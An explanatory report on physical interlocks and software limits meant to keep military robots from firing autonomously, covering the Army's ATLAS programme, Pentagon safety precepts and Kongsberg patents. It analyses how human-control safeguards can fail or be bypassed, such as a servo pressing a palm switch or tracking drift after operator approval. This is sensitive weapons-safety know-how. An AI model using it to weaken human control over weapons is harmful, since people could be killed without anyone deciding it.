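# Physical interlocks as a safeguard against autonomous firing by military robots

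## What a physical firing interlock is, and the promise made for one in 2019

A physical interlock on a weapon is a switch, contact or mechanical block that prevents firing until a person operates the device, whatever the weapon's software commands. Gunmakers fitted similar devices, such as the rifle's safety catch, to prevent accidents long before guns had computers. On vehicles and robots whose software can find a target and aim a gun at it, an interlock can also guard against the software firing the gun. If the software cannot operate the interlock, then in principle it cannot fire, however badly it malfunctions.

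The US Army made such a promise in 2019 for a programme called ATLAS. Two Army research centres, at Aberdeen in Maryland and Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, developed ATLAS as artificial intelligence (AI) for armoured vehicles. According to Breaking Defense (2020), the software searches infrared video for patterns that look like people or vehicles, highlights them on the crew's screen and passes targeting data to the system that aims the gun. For the first demonstration, the Army chose a 50 mm automatic cannon, which is smaller than the 120 mm gun on its M1 Abrams tank. ATLAS first stood for Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, but by 2020 "Aided" had replaced "Automated". *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020), a short Army video, advertised three engagements in the time that a crew normally needs for one.

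The promise about firing was a response to bad publicity. Early in 2019 the Army invited companies to an industry day and asked for technology to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3x faster" than crews manage by hand, according to the notice quoted in Defense Daily. In military usage, "engage" includes shooting. After the news site Quartz ran a headline about tanks becoming AI-powered killing machines, the Army added a paragraph to the notice saying that existing Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons still applied. Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* reprinted that paragraph. An Army official quoted in Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) denied that the Army was putting the machine in a position to kill anybody.

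Bob Stephan, the ATLAS project officer at Picatinny, gave a more concrete assurance in March 2019. In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS*, he explained that a soldier would have to depress the palm switch to start firing, and that otherwise "the firing pin will never get to the weapon". The Army would use this requirement to make sure that ATLAS could never fire autonomously. A palm switch sits in the gunner's control handle and disables the weapon unless the gunner keeps it squeezed. It is a type of hold-to-run control, or dead man's switch, which permits an action only while a person keeps operating it.

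A second statement followed in June, after Bruce Jette, then the Army's head of acquisition, had ordered an experimental automated turret that would use ATLAS. Breaking Defense's *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* reported that the software would not pull the trigger because it would have no physical connection to the trigger mechanism. This is a weaker commitment than Stephan's because the wording is the reporter's own and is not attributed to a named official.

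The June statement, though, describes the stronger engineering safeguard. An arming signal makes a weapon able to fire, and a trigger signal releases the shot. Stephan said the weapon could not fire unless the gunner squeezed the handle, which would still allow a computer to supply the trigger signal during a squeeze. Under the June statement, the computer has no connection to the trigger, so it cannot supply that signal whether or not someone is squeezing.

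An older military rifle project shows that a weapon can require action from the shooter's finger without that finger releasing the shot. Von Wahlde, who worked on the project, recalled in a message published by MilitarySpot that his team had replaced the trigger with a switch that armed the system. A solenoid, an electrically driven plunger, then pulled the actual trigger.

### The firing chain

The firing chain is the series of steps from detecting a target, through selecting, aiming and arming, to firing. On an M1, the crew does nearly all of it by hand, and the gunner works the switches by feel to avoid looking away from the sight. A well-trained crew can still complete the chain in seconds, according to Breaking Defense. The table compares that manual process with ATLAS as the Army described it in 2019. The entries for ammunition and range draw on the touchscreen turret the Army showed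 reporters in 2020.

| Step | M1 crew working by hand | Crew with ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The commander scans in all directions | ATLAS searches the sensor video and marks "objects of interest"; the crew keeps looking too |
| Judge whether it is hostile | Crew | Crew |
| Select | The commander picks a target for the gunner | The crew picks from the list that ATLAS offers |
| Aim | The commander can swing the turret; the gunner puts the cross-hairs on the target | ATLAS brings the gun to bear |
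| Choose ammunition | The gunner picks cannon or machine gun and tells the ballistic computer which round it is firing | The fire control system selects or recommends the round |
| Find the range | The gunner uses a laser | The fire control system works from ATLAS's targeting data |
| Arm | The gunner squeezes the palm switch | The gunner squeezes the palm switch |
| Release | The gunner pulls the trigger | The gunner pulls the trigger |

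ATLAS therefore takes over most of the work between noticing something and aiming the gun at it. The gunner still arms and fires the weapon. The gunner also judges whether a target is hostile, according to Don Reago, who directed the Army's night vision laboratory. He told Breaking Defense that the software might report a person who appears to carry a weapon but would leave the soldier to decide what that meant. This contradicts Breaking Defense's June article, which described ATLAS as designed to determine whether targets were hostile. Reago's account is probably the better guide to what the Army intended at the time, because his laboratory was building the software.

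Reago also wanted the crew involved well before the gunner pulled the trigger. They could switch ATLAS off, and they could add objects to the software's list or remove them. They would still train to search with their own eyes, with their heads out of the hatches if necessary. The gunner would then look through the gunsight, identify the target and decide whether to fire. Most of these measures are training and procedure. The palm switch makes the gunner squeeze a handle, but it works just as well if the gunner hasn't looked through the sight.

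### Blocks, breaks and rules in code

Engineers can stop an unwanted shot in several ways, and public statements about "safeguards" tend to run them together.

A mechanical block is a solid part that obstructs something that must move for the gun to fire, such as the firing pin or the trigger. The firing mechanism cannot operate until a person moves the block. Software cannot move it unless someone has fitted a motor that can.

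An electrical break is a gap in a circuit that the shot depends on. Suppose a gun needs current to drive its firing mechanism, and the palm switch is on the same line. While the switch is open, no current flows, so fire commands from a computer further up the line have no effect. Squeezing the handle closes the gap. The guarantee depends entirely on where the wires run. If the switch only signals its position to a computer, which then controls the current to the gun, the protection depends on software, even though the handle feels the same to the operator.

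That last arrangement is a software limit, which here means any rule in code that restricts where, when or against what a weapon may engage, or that requires approval first. The program checks the rule before sending the trigger signal. Unlike a palm switch, which passes current whatever the target is once its contact is closed, a software limit can permit fire at one vehicle and refuse it at the next, or block fire outside a boundary on a map. However, it is only as dependable as its code, the data the code reads and the processor that runs it.

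Stephan's sentence about the firing pin could describe either a mechanical block or an electrical break that cuts power to the pin's drive. In both cases, the squeeze would act on the gun without going through the targeting software. Breaking Defense described the tank gun's palm switch and trigger as purely mechanical, with no software component.

Weapon designers rarely rely on a single device. They combine several safety barriers, separate conditions that must all hold before the weapon can fire, so that one broken part does not release a shot. If the palm switch fails closed, the gun still cannot fire until the trigger is pulled. If each of two barriers fails once in a thousand uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a million uses. That calculation does not hold when there is a common-cause failure, a single fault or event that defeats several supposedly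 independent barriers at once. For example, two switches wired through the same cable may both fail about as often as the cable does.

All of this gets harder when the gunner is not sitting beside the gun. A remote weapon station is a gun mount that an operator aims and fires from a separate control panel, on a crewed vehicle or on a robot. *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* (Barth, 2026) reports that one of the two centres behind ATLAS put automated fire control software on such a station, which engaged drones while its vehicle was moving. When the station is on a robot some distance away, the operator's trigger squeeze can reach the gun only as a message, which electronics on the robot have to turn back into a closed contact or a moved part.

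### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate autonomous weapons usually sort them by where the human stands relative to the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. Jette gave Breaking Defense an unusually clear explanation of the first two categories.

With a human in the loop, a person approves each shot. In Jette's example, the system displays a target and requests permission to fire, and the person answers yes or no. The machine does the aiming. ATLAS, with its palm switch, is a human-in-the-loop system, but a weapon can have a human in the loop without a physical interlock if the person approves the shot by tapping a screen and software reads the tap.

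With a human on the loop, a person supervises while the weapon carries out engagements by itself. Jette imagined a system that identifies five targets and proposes an order. The human authorises the list, and the gun then engages only those five. His example is a slightly odd fit, because supervision usually means watching and being ready to intervene, whereas here the human contributes mainly before the first shot. The system would also need an automated trigger, which ATLAS did not have. A gunner who had to pull the trigger for every shot would be back in the loop.

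When the human is out of the loop, a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. This report uses "autonomous engagement" to mean the same thing. Trophy, an Israeli-made system that the Army has installed on M1 tanks, detects incoming anti-tank rockets and shoots them down automatically because people react too slowly. The crew could not veto an individual shot in the time available. For a firing interlock, it therefore makes little difference that the crew supervises Trophy from inside the tank, which some would call having a human on the loop.

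The Pentagon's own rule, Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by these categories. The Defense Department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Defense One wrote in 2019 that the directive gave humans a veto over armed robots, which is much stricter than that wording. According to Quartz, a Pentagon spokesperson pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive and advised against describing it as a requirement.

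So Stephan promised more than the policy demanded. The duty to allow appropriate judgement does not require a palm switch, and the assurance about ATLAS rested on a design decision within one programme. The policy may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued the following month that "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning.

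### What the disagreement is about

Stephan's assurance reflects the view that the surest way to keep a computer from firing a gun is to build the gun so that it physically cannot fire without a person's hand. Jette's plans for the automated turret lean towards trusting software limits, on the view that a machine may make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier if engineers have checked its code line by line and set its parameters correctly. Others, represented by War on the Rocks, locate human control in the judgement of the people who authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon, rather than in hardware or software.

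Much of the argument is about which failures an interlock can prevent. The 2012 version of the directive was concerned with "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The passages that the Federation of American Scientists quoted list jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations among the causes. An interlock clearly helps if the software issues a fire command while nobody is touching the handle. It is much less clear whether it helps when a contact has welded shut, or when the software has put the cross-hairs on the wrong truck and the gunner is already squeezing the handle.

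An interlock that stops faulty software from firing a weapon also may not stop the weapon's owner from removing it. Breaking Defense noted that a computer-controlled servo could press the switch in place of a hand. An interlock might therefore give outsiders very little evidence of what the weapon will do next year.

Automation bias is researchers' term for the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. If this habit leads a gunner to fire because the screen suggested it, it is doubtful that a human made the decision, even though a human hand fired the gun.

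The interlock also has to work in combat. The ATLAS team's slogan was "time is a weapon", reasoning that the side that sees the other and fires first usually survives a tank battle. A switch that an operator must hold down limits the gun to the speed of a human hand, and on a robot it also makes the gun depend on a radio link that an enemy has good reason to jam.

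## The case for hardware: how a held switch keeps a gun from firing

Safety engineers who favour a physical interlock claim only that a software error can't close its contacts. A software error is a mistake in the instructions that a processor carries out, and a pair of metal contacts held apart by a spring carries out no instructions. The engineers therefore don't have to prove that the targeting software is good or know how bad it is.

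A held switch is easier to test than autonomous software. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018), a US Army presentation to a conference on fuzes, reported an estimate that the testing burden grows exponentially with a system's autonomy because the number of possible states increases so rapidly. For example, a program that depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions can meet about a trillion combinations of them. The switch's contact has only two positions, and a technician can try both in a minute. The presentation also rated the methods for reducing AI's risks as immature at best. That rating is eight years old and may be out of date, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

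The palm switch that Bob Stephan described for ATLAS does not protect against a stray fire command while the gunner is squeezing it. If, for example, the gunner squeezes it for 30 seconds during an hour's patrol, a stray command that is equally likely at any moment would have a 1 in 120 chance of arriving while the contact is closed. Real faults are probably less evenly spread, because software does most of its firing-related work during an engagement, when the gunner is likely to be squeezing the switch. The separation from the trigger that Breaking Defense reported in June 2019 would also protect against stray commands during those 30 seconds.

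### The switch in the handle

A basic palm switch needs little more than two contacts and a spring. The gunner's hand presses the contacts together, and the spring separates them when the hand relaxes. A gunner who faints or falls off the seat therefore disables the gun without deciding to. An ordinary safety catch can't do this, because it stays where the last person left it.

Engineers can make the rest of the circuit behave like the held switch by designing the gun to need current to fire but none to stay safe. A flat battery or a severed cable then stops the gun from firing, just as letting go of the switch does. If an electromagnet had to hold a safety block in place instead, a broken cable would release the block. The drawback of the safer design is that the gun cannot fire when its wiring fails, and a crew under fire may well consider that the worse failure.

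To make a shot depend on both the palm switch and the trigger, a designer wires them in series, so that current must pass through both to reach the gun. If they were wired in parallel, either one alone could fire it. But contacts in series stop only current that arrives from upstream. If a chafed cable lets current onto the wire between the last contact and the gun, the gun may fire even with every switch open. Designers therefore want that last stretch of wire to be short, well insulated and unpowered for as long as possible.

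The last of these is a design rule in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), which calls for isolating a weapon's power until as late in the sequence as practical. In the guide's first example, a short circuit on an armed drone can't ignite a missile's motor if no power has reached the missile. In the second, a defensive weapon that mistakes a false radar image for an attack can't release its energy if the power source is still isolated. The radar example is close to what the Army promised for ATLAS, since a gap in a circuit stops the shot after a false sensor reading has misled the machine.

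Contacts can also weld together when they close on a heavy current, because an arc between them may melt the metal. On an emergency stop button, the designer can use the force of the operator's hand to break the weld. A hold-to-run control opens when the operator lets go, so only the spring is left to break it. A second contact in series still breaks the circuit if the first welds, as long as the same surge doesn't weld both.

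A simple palm switch closes for any squeeze, including the convulsive grip of someone terrified or who has just received an electric shock. Makers of industrial robots deal with this by fitting a three-position enabling switch to the handheld unit that a technician carries while working close to a moving arm. A moderate grip closes the contacts and lets the robot move. Letting go or squeezing hard opens them. After a hard squeeze, the technician must release the switch completely before it will enable the robot again. The force of a hard squeeze can also help to part the contacts, which is an advantage over relying on a spring alone.

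It isn't obvious that a gunner should have a switch that also disables the gun when squeezed hard. Stopping a factory robot is almost always safe, so a switch that stops it too readily only reduces production a little. But a gunner in a lurching vehicle may grip the handle hard for good reasons, and disabling the gun then could get the crew killed. Stephan spoke only of a switch that the soldier has to depress, which suggests the simpler kind. That switch would disable the gun if the gunner let go, but not if the gunner clenched the handle.

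### Where the barrier sits in the gun

A contact can prevent a shot only if the gun needs whatever the contact interrupts, and guns differ in what they need.

In many rifles and machine guns, a compressed spring stores the energy that drives the firing pin or the bolt, and a small catch called the sear holds the spring back. On a remote mount, a solenoid can pull the trigger or move the sear, much as one did in the rifle project von Wahlde recalled. An open contact in the solenoid's circuit blocks any electrical command from upstream, whether from a person or a computer. But the contact does not hold the sear in place, so a hard knock or a worn sear could release the spring with no current flowing. A mechanical block across the sear or the firing pin prevents this.

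Automatic weapons of this type use the energy of each shot to load the next one, so if the sear fails to catch again, the gun can keep firing after the gunner has released every control.

A chain gun runs on external power. An electric motor turns a chain that drives the bolt, which pushes a round into the chamber, locks, fires it and pulls out the empty case. If the motor loses current, the gun stops once its moving parts lose their momentum. Releasing a switch in the motor's supply therefore gives much firmer control over a chain gun than over a gun that reloads itself.

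Other guns, including many large tank guns, ignite the round electrically. A contact touches the base of the cartridge and passes current through a primer, which lights the propellant. Once the round is chambered and the breech is closed, the gun can fire without any part moving, so the circuit provides almost all the protection and stray current is the main worry. A designer can add a second contact, or connect the firing line to the gun's metal frame until the crew arms it, so that stray current drains away. When Breaking Defense called a tank gun's palm switch and trigger purely mechanical, it probably meant only that they contain no software.

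A switch cannot stop a round from igniting in the heat of the chamber. Gun crews call this a cook-off, and it happens without a firing pin or an electric current.

The gun used for ATLAS, Northrop Grumman's prototype XM913, is a chain gun, as Breaking Defense reported from the trials at Aberdeen in 2020. In a chain gun, a motor drives the bolt, which carries the firing pin and generally rests at the rear between bursts, away from the chamber. If the palm switch interrupts the motor's power, the bolt never travels forward and the pin never reaches a cartridge. This may explain Stephan's remark that, without the palm switch, "the firing pin will never get to the weapon". The pin is part of the weapon, so Stephan may have meant "round" instead of "weapon".

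That reading depends on what connects the handle to the motor. A motor strong enough to work a 50 mm gun draws far more current than a small switch can safely carry, so the switch probably operates another device. If that device is a relay, an electromagnet that moves a larger contact, then there is no software between the handle and the gun, and the engineers' argument holds. If it is an electronic motor controller that reads the handle's position, the switch is in effect a software limit, though the controller's program may be far simpler than the targeting software.

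Lopez (2020), in *Army engineers develop greater lethality, speed to support future combat vehicle*, described the gun as part of an armament system that integrates the weapon with its ammunition, fire control and sensors. In such a system, a computer could sit at many points between the switch and the gun. Stephan's promise that ATLAS would never fire autonomously is convincing if the switch operates a relay, but would need checking if it operates a controller.

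### Independent barriers and shared causes

Any single barrier can fail, so the detailed notes in both the 2007 guide and its successor, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), call for at least two independent safety features, each able on its own to prevent the weapon from firing or launching.

Fuze designers have worked on this problem for a long time. A fuze sets off the explosive in a shell or missile, and it has to stay harmless through years of storage and rough handling. Both guides refer designers of armed robots to MIL-STD-1316, a US military design standard for fuze safety. In the 2021 guide, the Department added that AI should not be able to subvert the arming safety features designed to such standards. It also asked for designs in which a fuze can't arm prematurely even if all its electrical safety features fail.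 In practice, that seems to require at least one non-electrical barrier.

The 2007 guide also advised designers to use environmental forces to enable safety features wherever possible. Firing an artillery shell, for example, accelerates it violently and then spins it rapidly. A lock that needs both forces will release in flight. Ordinary accidents rarely supply both, since a shell that falls off a lorry, for instance, gets a jolt but hardly any spin.

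A palm switch and a trigger worked by the same gunner are only partly independent. They may have separate contacts, so a fault in one leaves the other working, and requiring both also protects against accidental movements. But a gunner who mistakenly believes that the vehicle in the sight is hostile will squeeze the switch and pull the trigger for the same reason, so the second control adds almost no protection against that mistake.

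When a command travels as data, including by radio, designers can give it a distinctive pattern that is unlikely to occur by accident. Both guides call for "unique" messages that the weapon validates before acting on them. For example, if a weapon accepts only one pattern of 24 binary digits, a random burst of noise of that length will match it about once in 16.8 million tries. A short circuit that puts a steady voltage on the line won't match it unless the pattern is all ones or all zeros.

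This protects well against electrical noise but much less well against a computer that stores the correct pattern, because a software error could send that pattern perfectly. The guides therefore also call for each message to result from a separate action by whoever controls the weapon.

How much a set of barriers achieves depends mainly on what they share. Take an illustrative gun with three barriers, each of which fails to block an unwanted shot once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

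0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three at once, such as water in a connector that they share. That cause alone has a probability of

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000. The remaining, independent failures add less than one in a billion, so the total is still about 5 in 100,000, which is roughly 50,000 times the original figure.

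Under the same assumptions, a gun with only two barriers would fail about 5.1 times in 100,000, so the third barrier removes less than 2% of the risk. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1%, perhaps by running separate cables to separate power supplies, would cut the risk fivefold, to about 1 in 100,000. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate. Still, a designer with money for one improvement will often do better to separate the existing barriers than to add another.

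Software barriers are especially likely to share a point of failure. The 2007 guide describes a research aircraft whose flight control computer crashed on the ground the day before a flight, because a memory conflict had allowed code with no safety role to overwrite safety-critical data. Two software rules that seem independent may be stored in the same memory and run on the same processor. In 2021 the Department of Defense advised separating safety-related software physically and functionally, and gave the example of a ground robot that runs its stability checks on a different processor from its autonomous navigation. Such separation reduces the overlap, but a switch contact avoids it altogether because it has no processor.

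A hardware barrier may fail without anyone noticing. If one of two contacts in series welds shut, the gun still fires when the gunner squeezes the handle and does not fire when the gunner lets go, because the other contact still works. The gun seems normal in use, although only one of its two barriers remains.

The reliability of the contacts depends heavily on how often they are inspected. Suppose each contact has a 1 in 1,000 chance of welding in any month. If a technician tests it every month and repairs any failure, it is failed about 0.05% of the time on average. With yearly tests, this rises to about 0.6%. For two independent contacts, the chance that both have failed grows with the square of the interval between tests, so it is about 144 times as high with yearly tests as with monthly ones.

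On a crewed vehicle, somebody can often check a safety by sight or touch. The 2007 guide warns that this protection can be lost when engineers move a gun to a robot. Its example is a mechanical safety on a gun mount, which an operator in a crewed system can easily verify. On an unmanned vehicle, the same safety may still work, but nobody is beside it to check. The Department's rule for such cases was to treat the robot as unsafe until a safe state can be verified. In 2021 it also asked for the weapon's safety status to reach whoever controls the robot, who must then rely on a sensor and a display instead of checking the safety directly.

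### What the Pentagon's safety guides require before a robot fires

The guides give their advice as precepts, broad safety goals that leave the design to engineers. Specialists from the armed services, NASA, industry and universities helped to prepare the 2007 version and checked the precepts against more than 115 policies, standards and other documents. The Department reported that neither its own policies nor those of the services covered twelve of the precepts. These included the ones on isolating weapon power, uncommanded fire, common-cause failures and the number of messages needed to fire. However, existing engineering standards already dealt with parts of the subject.

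The precept on messages is the most specific. It requires at least two independent messages in the right order, each resulting from a separate action, and adds that both should not originate within the robot. A robot therefore may not fire just because it has received an order to arm, even if it had already selected a target when the order arrived. The guide's example for a robot armed with machine guns or smoke grenades has three separate actions, so an accidental shot would take three mistakes.

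The Department's 2021 revision kept most of this and added precepts about autonomy. The table compares the parts that concern firing.

| Matter | Department of Defense, 2007 | Department of Defense, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may control the weapon | An "authorized entity", human or machine | A "control entity", human or software |
| Commands needed to fire | Two independent messages in sequence; a precept of its own, worded "shall" | Two independent messages in sequence; a detailed note, worded "should" |
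| Weapon power | Isolate it until as late as practical | Isolate it, verifiably, until there is intent to fire |
| Shared failures | Minimise them; use at least two independent safety features | The same, plus safeguards against failures that a human on board would have prevented |
| AI and firing | No separate precept | Notes say that AI should not control firing |
| Human consent | No separate precept | A human consents, or a control entity does so under criteria that the operator set or verified |

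The version of the precepts that Fornoff presented in 2018 still said that designers "shall" prevent unintended fire, that autonomy "shall" engage only targets a human has defined in advance, and that the operator "must" be able to abort the mission. In 2021 the Department changed all three to "should" and qualified the ability to abort with "if appropriate and feasible". The difference is smaller than it looks, because neither edition is binding in the way a regulation is. The 2007 edition explained that "shall" only reflected the safety community's level of concern. Programmes that depart from the 2021 precepts should record their engineering reasons and have the appropriate authority review the added risk.

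### Whether any precept requires a human hand

No precept in either edition requires a person to hold a switch, or even to act before each shot. In 2007 the Department allowed the authorised entity to be a machine, and noted that control might pass from one machine to another. Requiring two separate messages can stop a single fault from firing a weapon, but two machines could send them. In one example, a drone's satellite positioning keeps its weapons from arming until it is inside a selected area, and the fire command then comes from a different entity, which is not specified as human.

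A clearer example is a Navy weapon system with a mode called AUTO-SPECIAL. Once someone switches the mode on, the system detects aircraft and other airborne objects, evaluates the threat, assigns weapons and engages until it has destroyed its targets, all without human input. The Department of Defense listed this mode as an example under the two-message precept, so it evidently didn't read the precept as requiring a person for every shot.

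The 2021 precept on consent is closer to Stephan's assurance. Under it, a weapon should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a control entity under criteria, such as a location, time or event, that the operator established or verified beforehand. A human also has to consent to the start of the mission, and human control over the decision to fire is described as preferable in the accompanying explanation. But the launch may itself count as authorisation to engage, so the last human act could come well before the shot, and before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will shoot at.

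Some of the notes seem to set a stricter requirement. In one, the Department of Defense wrote that AI should not control the engage and fire functions. In another, it wrote that AI cannot control weapons, their firing circuits or other systems that release hazardous energy. These statements are hard to reconcile with a precept that lets software consent to a shot. Reading that precept as covering only simple, predictable software, and not AI, doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because in its notes on consent the department tells operators to set starting conditions for any AI behaviour before the weapon's release, and a separate precept allows autonomous systems to select and engage targets that a human has defined in advance.

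The drafters were more likely thinking about different accidents. The stated purpose of the note on firing circuits is to prevent the inadvertent release of energy. A robot could comply by keeping AI out of the arming and ignition hardware while still letting an AI system decide when to request a shot. The gun would then be well protected against going off by accident, but it would still fire when the AI system requested a shot.

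The strictest requirement for human involvement applies to target selection. If an algorithm recommends human targets, the operator must make the final decision before the robot can engage them. The Department allowed an exception after senior-level review, and it required the operator to make a decision without specifying which control the operator must use.

That last omission would allow consent by touchscreen. A Breaking Defense reporter tried a turret at Aberdeen in 2020 in which a touchscreen had replaced the usual buttons, switches and scopes. The reporter disengaged a safety, tapped a target and watched from about 20 yards away as the gun swung towards it. Firing would have required pressing one more button, which the Army had not enabled for the visit. The reporter did not mention a palm switch. If the Army put those controls on a robot, an operator who tapped "arm" and then "fire"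 could satisfy the 2021 precept on human consent, even if software processed both taps.

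## Weapons that the operator permits and the computer fires

When a robot is a kilometre away, the operator's squeeze of a handle usually has to reach the gun by radio, as data. No rod or linkage can span that distance, and a long cable would limit where the robot could go and would probably snag.

When the operator releases a wired palm switch, its contacts open and the current stops. Over a radio link, the release has no effect at the gun until a new message arrives, and if that message is lost, the last one the robot received still indicates that the switch is squeezed. Designers therefore make the permission expire unless the panel renews it many times a second. If the renewals stop, the gun's electronics respond as if the operator had let go.

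### How a squeeze crosses a network

*System and method for operating a safety-critical device* (2015), a patent application by Hellum, Nilssen and Austad of the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg, describes a remote weapon station whose computer divides time into short slots and sends the operator's panel a timestamped request in each. The panel replies with the current positions of its switches and the same timestamp, so the station can detect replies delayed by the network. If no reply comes, the station treats the connection as lost and disables the safety barrier that depends on it.

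Radios routinely lose data, so the engineers let designers tolerate some missing replies, though this slows the response to a failed link. If the slots last 50 milliseconds and the station disables the gun after three missed replies in a row, the gun could stay live for about 0.2 seconds after the link fails, long enough for a machine gun firing 600 rounds a minute to fire two. A stricter setting would shorten that time but disable the gun more often in ordinary use.

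The barrier can also reset automatically once the link has worked properly for a set period, which the engineers suggest could be anywhere from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds. If the operator has held the handle throughout, the gun would then be live again unless the designer also requires a fresh squeeze.

Another check is meant to stop an operator who controls several guns from firing one while watching the video from another. The panel sends the weapon station an identifier taken from the video on the operator's screen, and the station lets the gun move or fire only if the identifier matches its own.

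Kongsberg later added an emergency stop, described in *Method and system for operating a safety-critical device via a non-secure network* (2023). Its switch controls two barriers, which must carry opposite signals. A high signal on the first and a low signal on the second enable the weapon, and the reverse disables it. If both signals are the same, the system treats that as a fault and stays off, so a power failure that drives both low can't enable the weapon. The robot also reports the actual state of its circuit, which a light on the operator's panel shows as green, red or, after a fault, dark. The company estimates that dangerous failures would be rarer than required by the strictest level of IEC 61508, an international safety standard.

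### Three signals, one of them from a hand

The operator can still work every control by hand in these designs, but not in Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace's *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (US patent 11946710, granted in April 2024). There, a computer on the robot, which the company calls a "robotic operator", sends the trigger signal after a person has given permission.

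Live video needs a high-bandwidth radio link, which has a fairly short range, whereas the state of a few switches can be sent over a slower link that reaches much further. An operator who has lost the video can't aim the gun, so Kongsberg has the robot aim and fire, and sends the operator's permission over the long-range link.

The company describes five levels of autonomy. At the first three, a person fires the gun, with increasing help from software. At level 4, the robot finds a target and prompts the operator, who authorises the engagement. At level 5, the operator authorises a limited engagement in advance, for example against one class of object in a defined area, and then supervises it. The patent is meant to cover levels 4 and 5.

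At both levels, the gun fires only if its fire control computer is receiving three signals, named PALM, ARM and TRIG. PALM activates the weapon, ARM is the arming signal and TRIG is the trigger signal.

| Signal | When a person operates the gun | When the robot operates the gun |
|---|---|---|
| PALM | The operator's palm switch | An enable signal that software sets after the operator hands over control |
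| ARM | The operator's arming switch | The operator's physical arming switch, through hardware barriers |
| TRIG | The operator's trigger | Software on the robot's targeting computer |

The column for manual operation is partly an inference. The company says that its fire control computer treats the robot as just another operator. In the company's earlier design, the operator's own controls work each barrier.

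When the robot has control, the operator enables it once, and software then keeps the PALM signal on while the robot searches for targets. The signal's name is misleading in this mode because the operator does not have to hold a switch by hand. ARM is then the only one of the three signals that runs from a physical switch in front of the operator, through hardware barriers, to the gun.

Kongsberg considered handling the whole process with separate programs on the robot's computer, or adding a separate circuit card to that computer. It rejected both because the robot's decision would still have been made at a single point. ARM travels by another route, so a fault in the targeting software can't supply all three signals.

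The design appears to satisfy the Pentagon's precept that a weapon should need two independent messages, at least one of them from outside the robot, since PALM and ARM both start with the operator. It is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's 2021 note that AI should not control firing, because TRIG comes from a computer that typically finds its targets with neural networks.

### From setup to shot

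The patent's example of an engagement runs as follows:

1. The operator sends the robot its rules for the area, such as what to detect, when to lock on and when it may fire.
2. The operator hands over control with an enable signal, which a control unit on the robot passes to the fire control computer as PALM.
3. The robot scans a sector, and its software reports any threat that scores above a set confidence level.
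4. The targeting computer assesses the video and locks on to a target.
5. The computer asks the operator for authorisation. The request may contain still images, the type of threat and a map of the target, the weapon and friendly forces.
6. The operator authorises the shot by choosing a weapon, such as a gun or a missile, and sending ARM.
7. The targeting computer checks that it kept a high-confidence lock during the wait, that the answer came within an acceptable time and that all system states stayed stable.
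8. The computer may refine the aim. It then notifies the operator that it is about to fire and sends TRIG.

The checks in step 7 are there because ARM signals to the fire control computer that a particular weapon may fire, but doesn't specify the target. If the operator approves a shot at one truck and the tracking software drifts to the truck behind it, ARM stays on and the hardware barriers can't detect the change. To reduce this risk, Kongsberg raises the confidence that the tracker must maintain while the robot waits for an answer. The company also requires an unbroken track and a time limit, and suggests a boundary on the target's position. The hardware enforces the need for the operator's permission, but the limits that tie that permission to the target the operator saw are all in software.

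The time limit also matters because a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in ten seconds, which is easily enough to step out of a doorway and stand beside the target. The three checks in step 7 test whether the target is still the same and the system is still healthy, but not whether somebody else has arrived. An operator with live video might notice and withdraw ARM, but one working from a still image probably wouldn't. The notice before firing gives the operator a last chance to intervene, but the company specifies no minimum delay between the notice and the shot.

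The patent also does not require the operator to hold the arming switch down. After the shot, the robot sends a damage assessment, and the operator "can then deactivate" the authorisation. That wording suggests that the switch stays on until someone turns it off, unlike a hold-to-run control. If so, a distracted operator could leave the weapon armed, and only the robot's software would prevent it from firing at a new target under the old permission.

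At level 5, the operator would presumably have to send ARM before the robot had found a target. The same switch and barriers would then permit whatever the robot's rules allowed. Someone inspecting only the wiring couldn't tell which level the robot was working at.

### Lost links and simultaneous failures

Kongsberg's system continuously tests the channels from the operator for lost connections and transmission errors. A severe fault switches off the signal that the channel carries, and the gun stops because it needs all three signals to fire. The robot produces TRIG on board, so losing the radio link stops the gun only by cutting off PALM and ARM. An enemy can also cut off these two signals with a jammer.

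The company also claims that an error in the operator's panel could cause an unintended shot only if three independent units failed while the robot was requesting authorisation. For an error in the control unit or the targeting computer, it claims that two would have to fail.

The figure for the control unit seems reasonable only when no request is open. That unit sets PALM and passes ARM along, so a bad enough fault might supply both, and the targeting computer would then have to send TRIG by mistake for the weapon to fire. But while a request is open, the targeting computer is waiting for ARM, and even in perfect working order it could treat a false ARM as the operator's approval and fire.

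A separate software confirmation from the operator's panel would close this gap, and the design may include one. The company describes programs at both ends that handle authorisation, as well as the hardware signal. However, it uses "authorization signal" for ARM in one passage and for TRIG in another. In its step-by-step example, the targeting computer detects the approval from the status of ARM. If that status alone counts as approval, a single false signal at the wrong moment could release a shot that nobody approved. The reliability of the arming barrier would then matter far more than the number of units.

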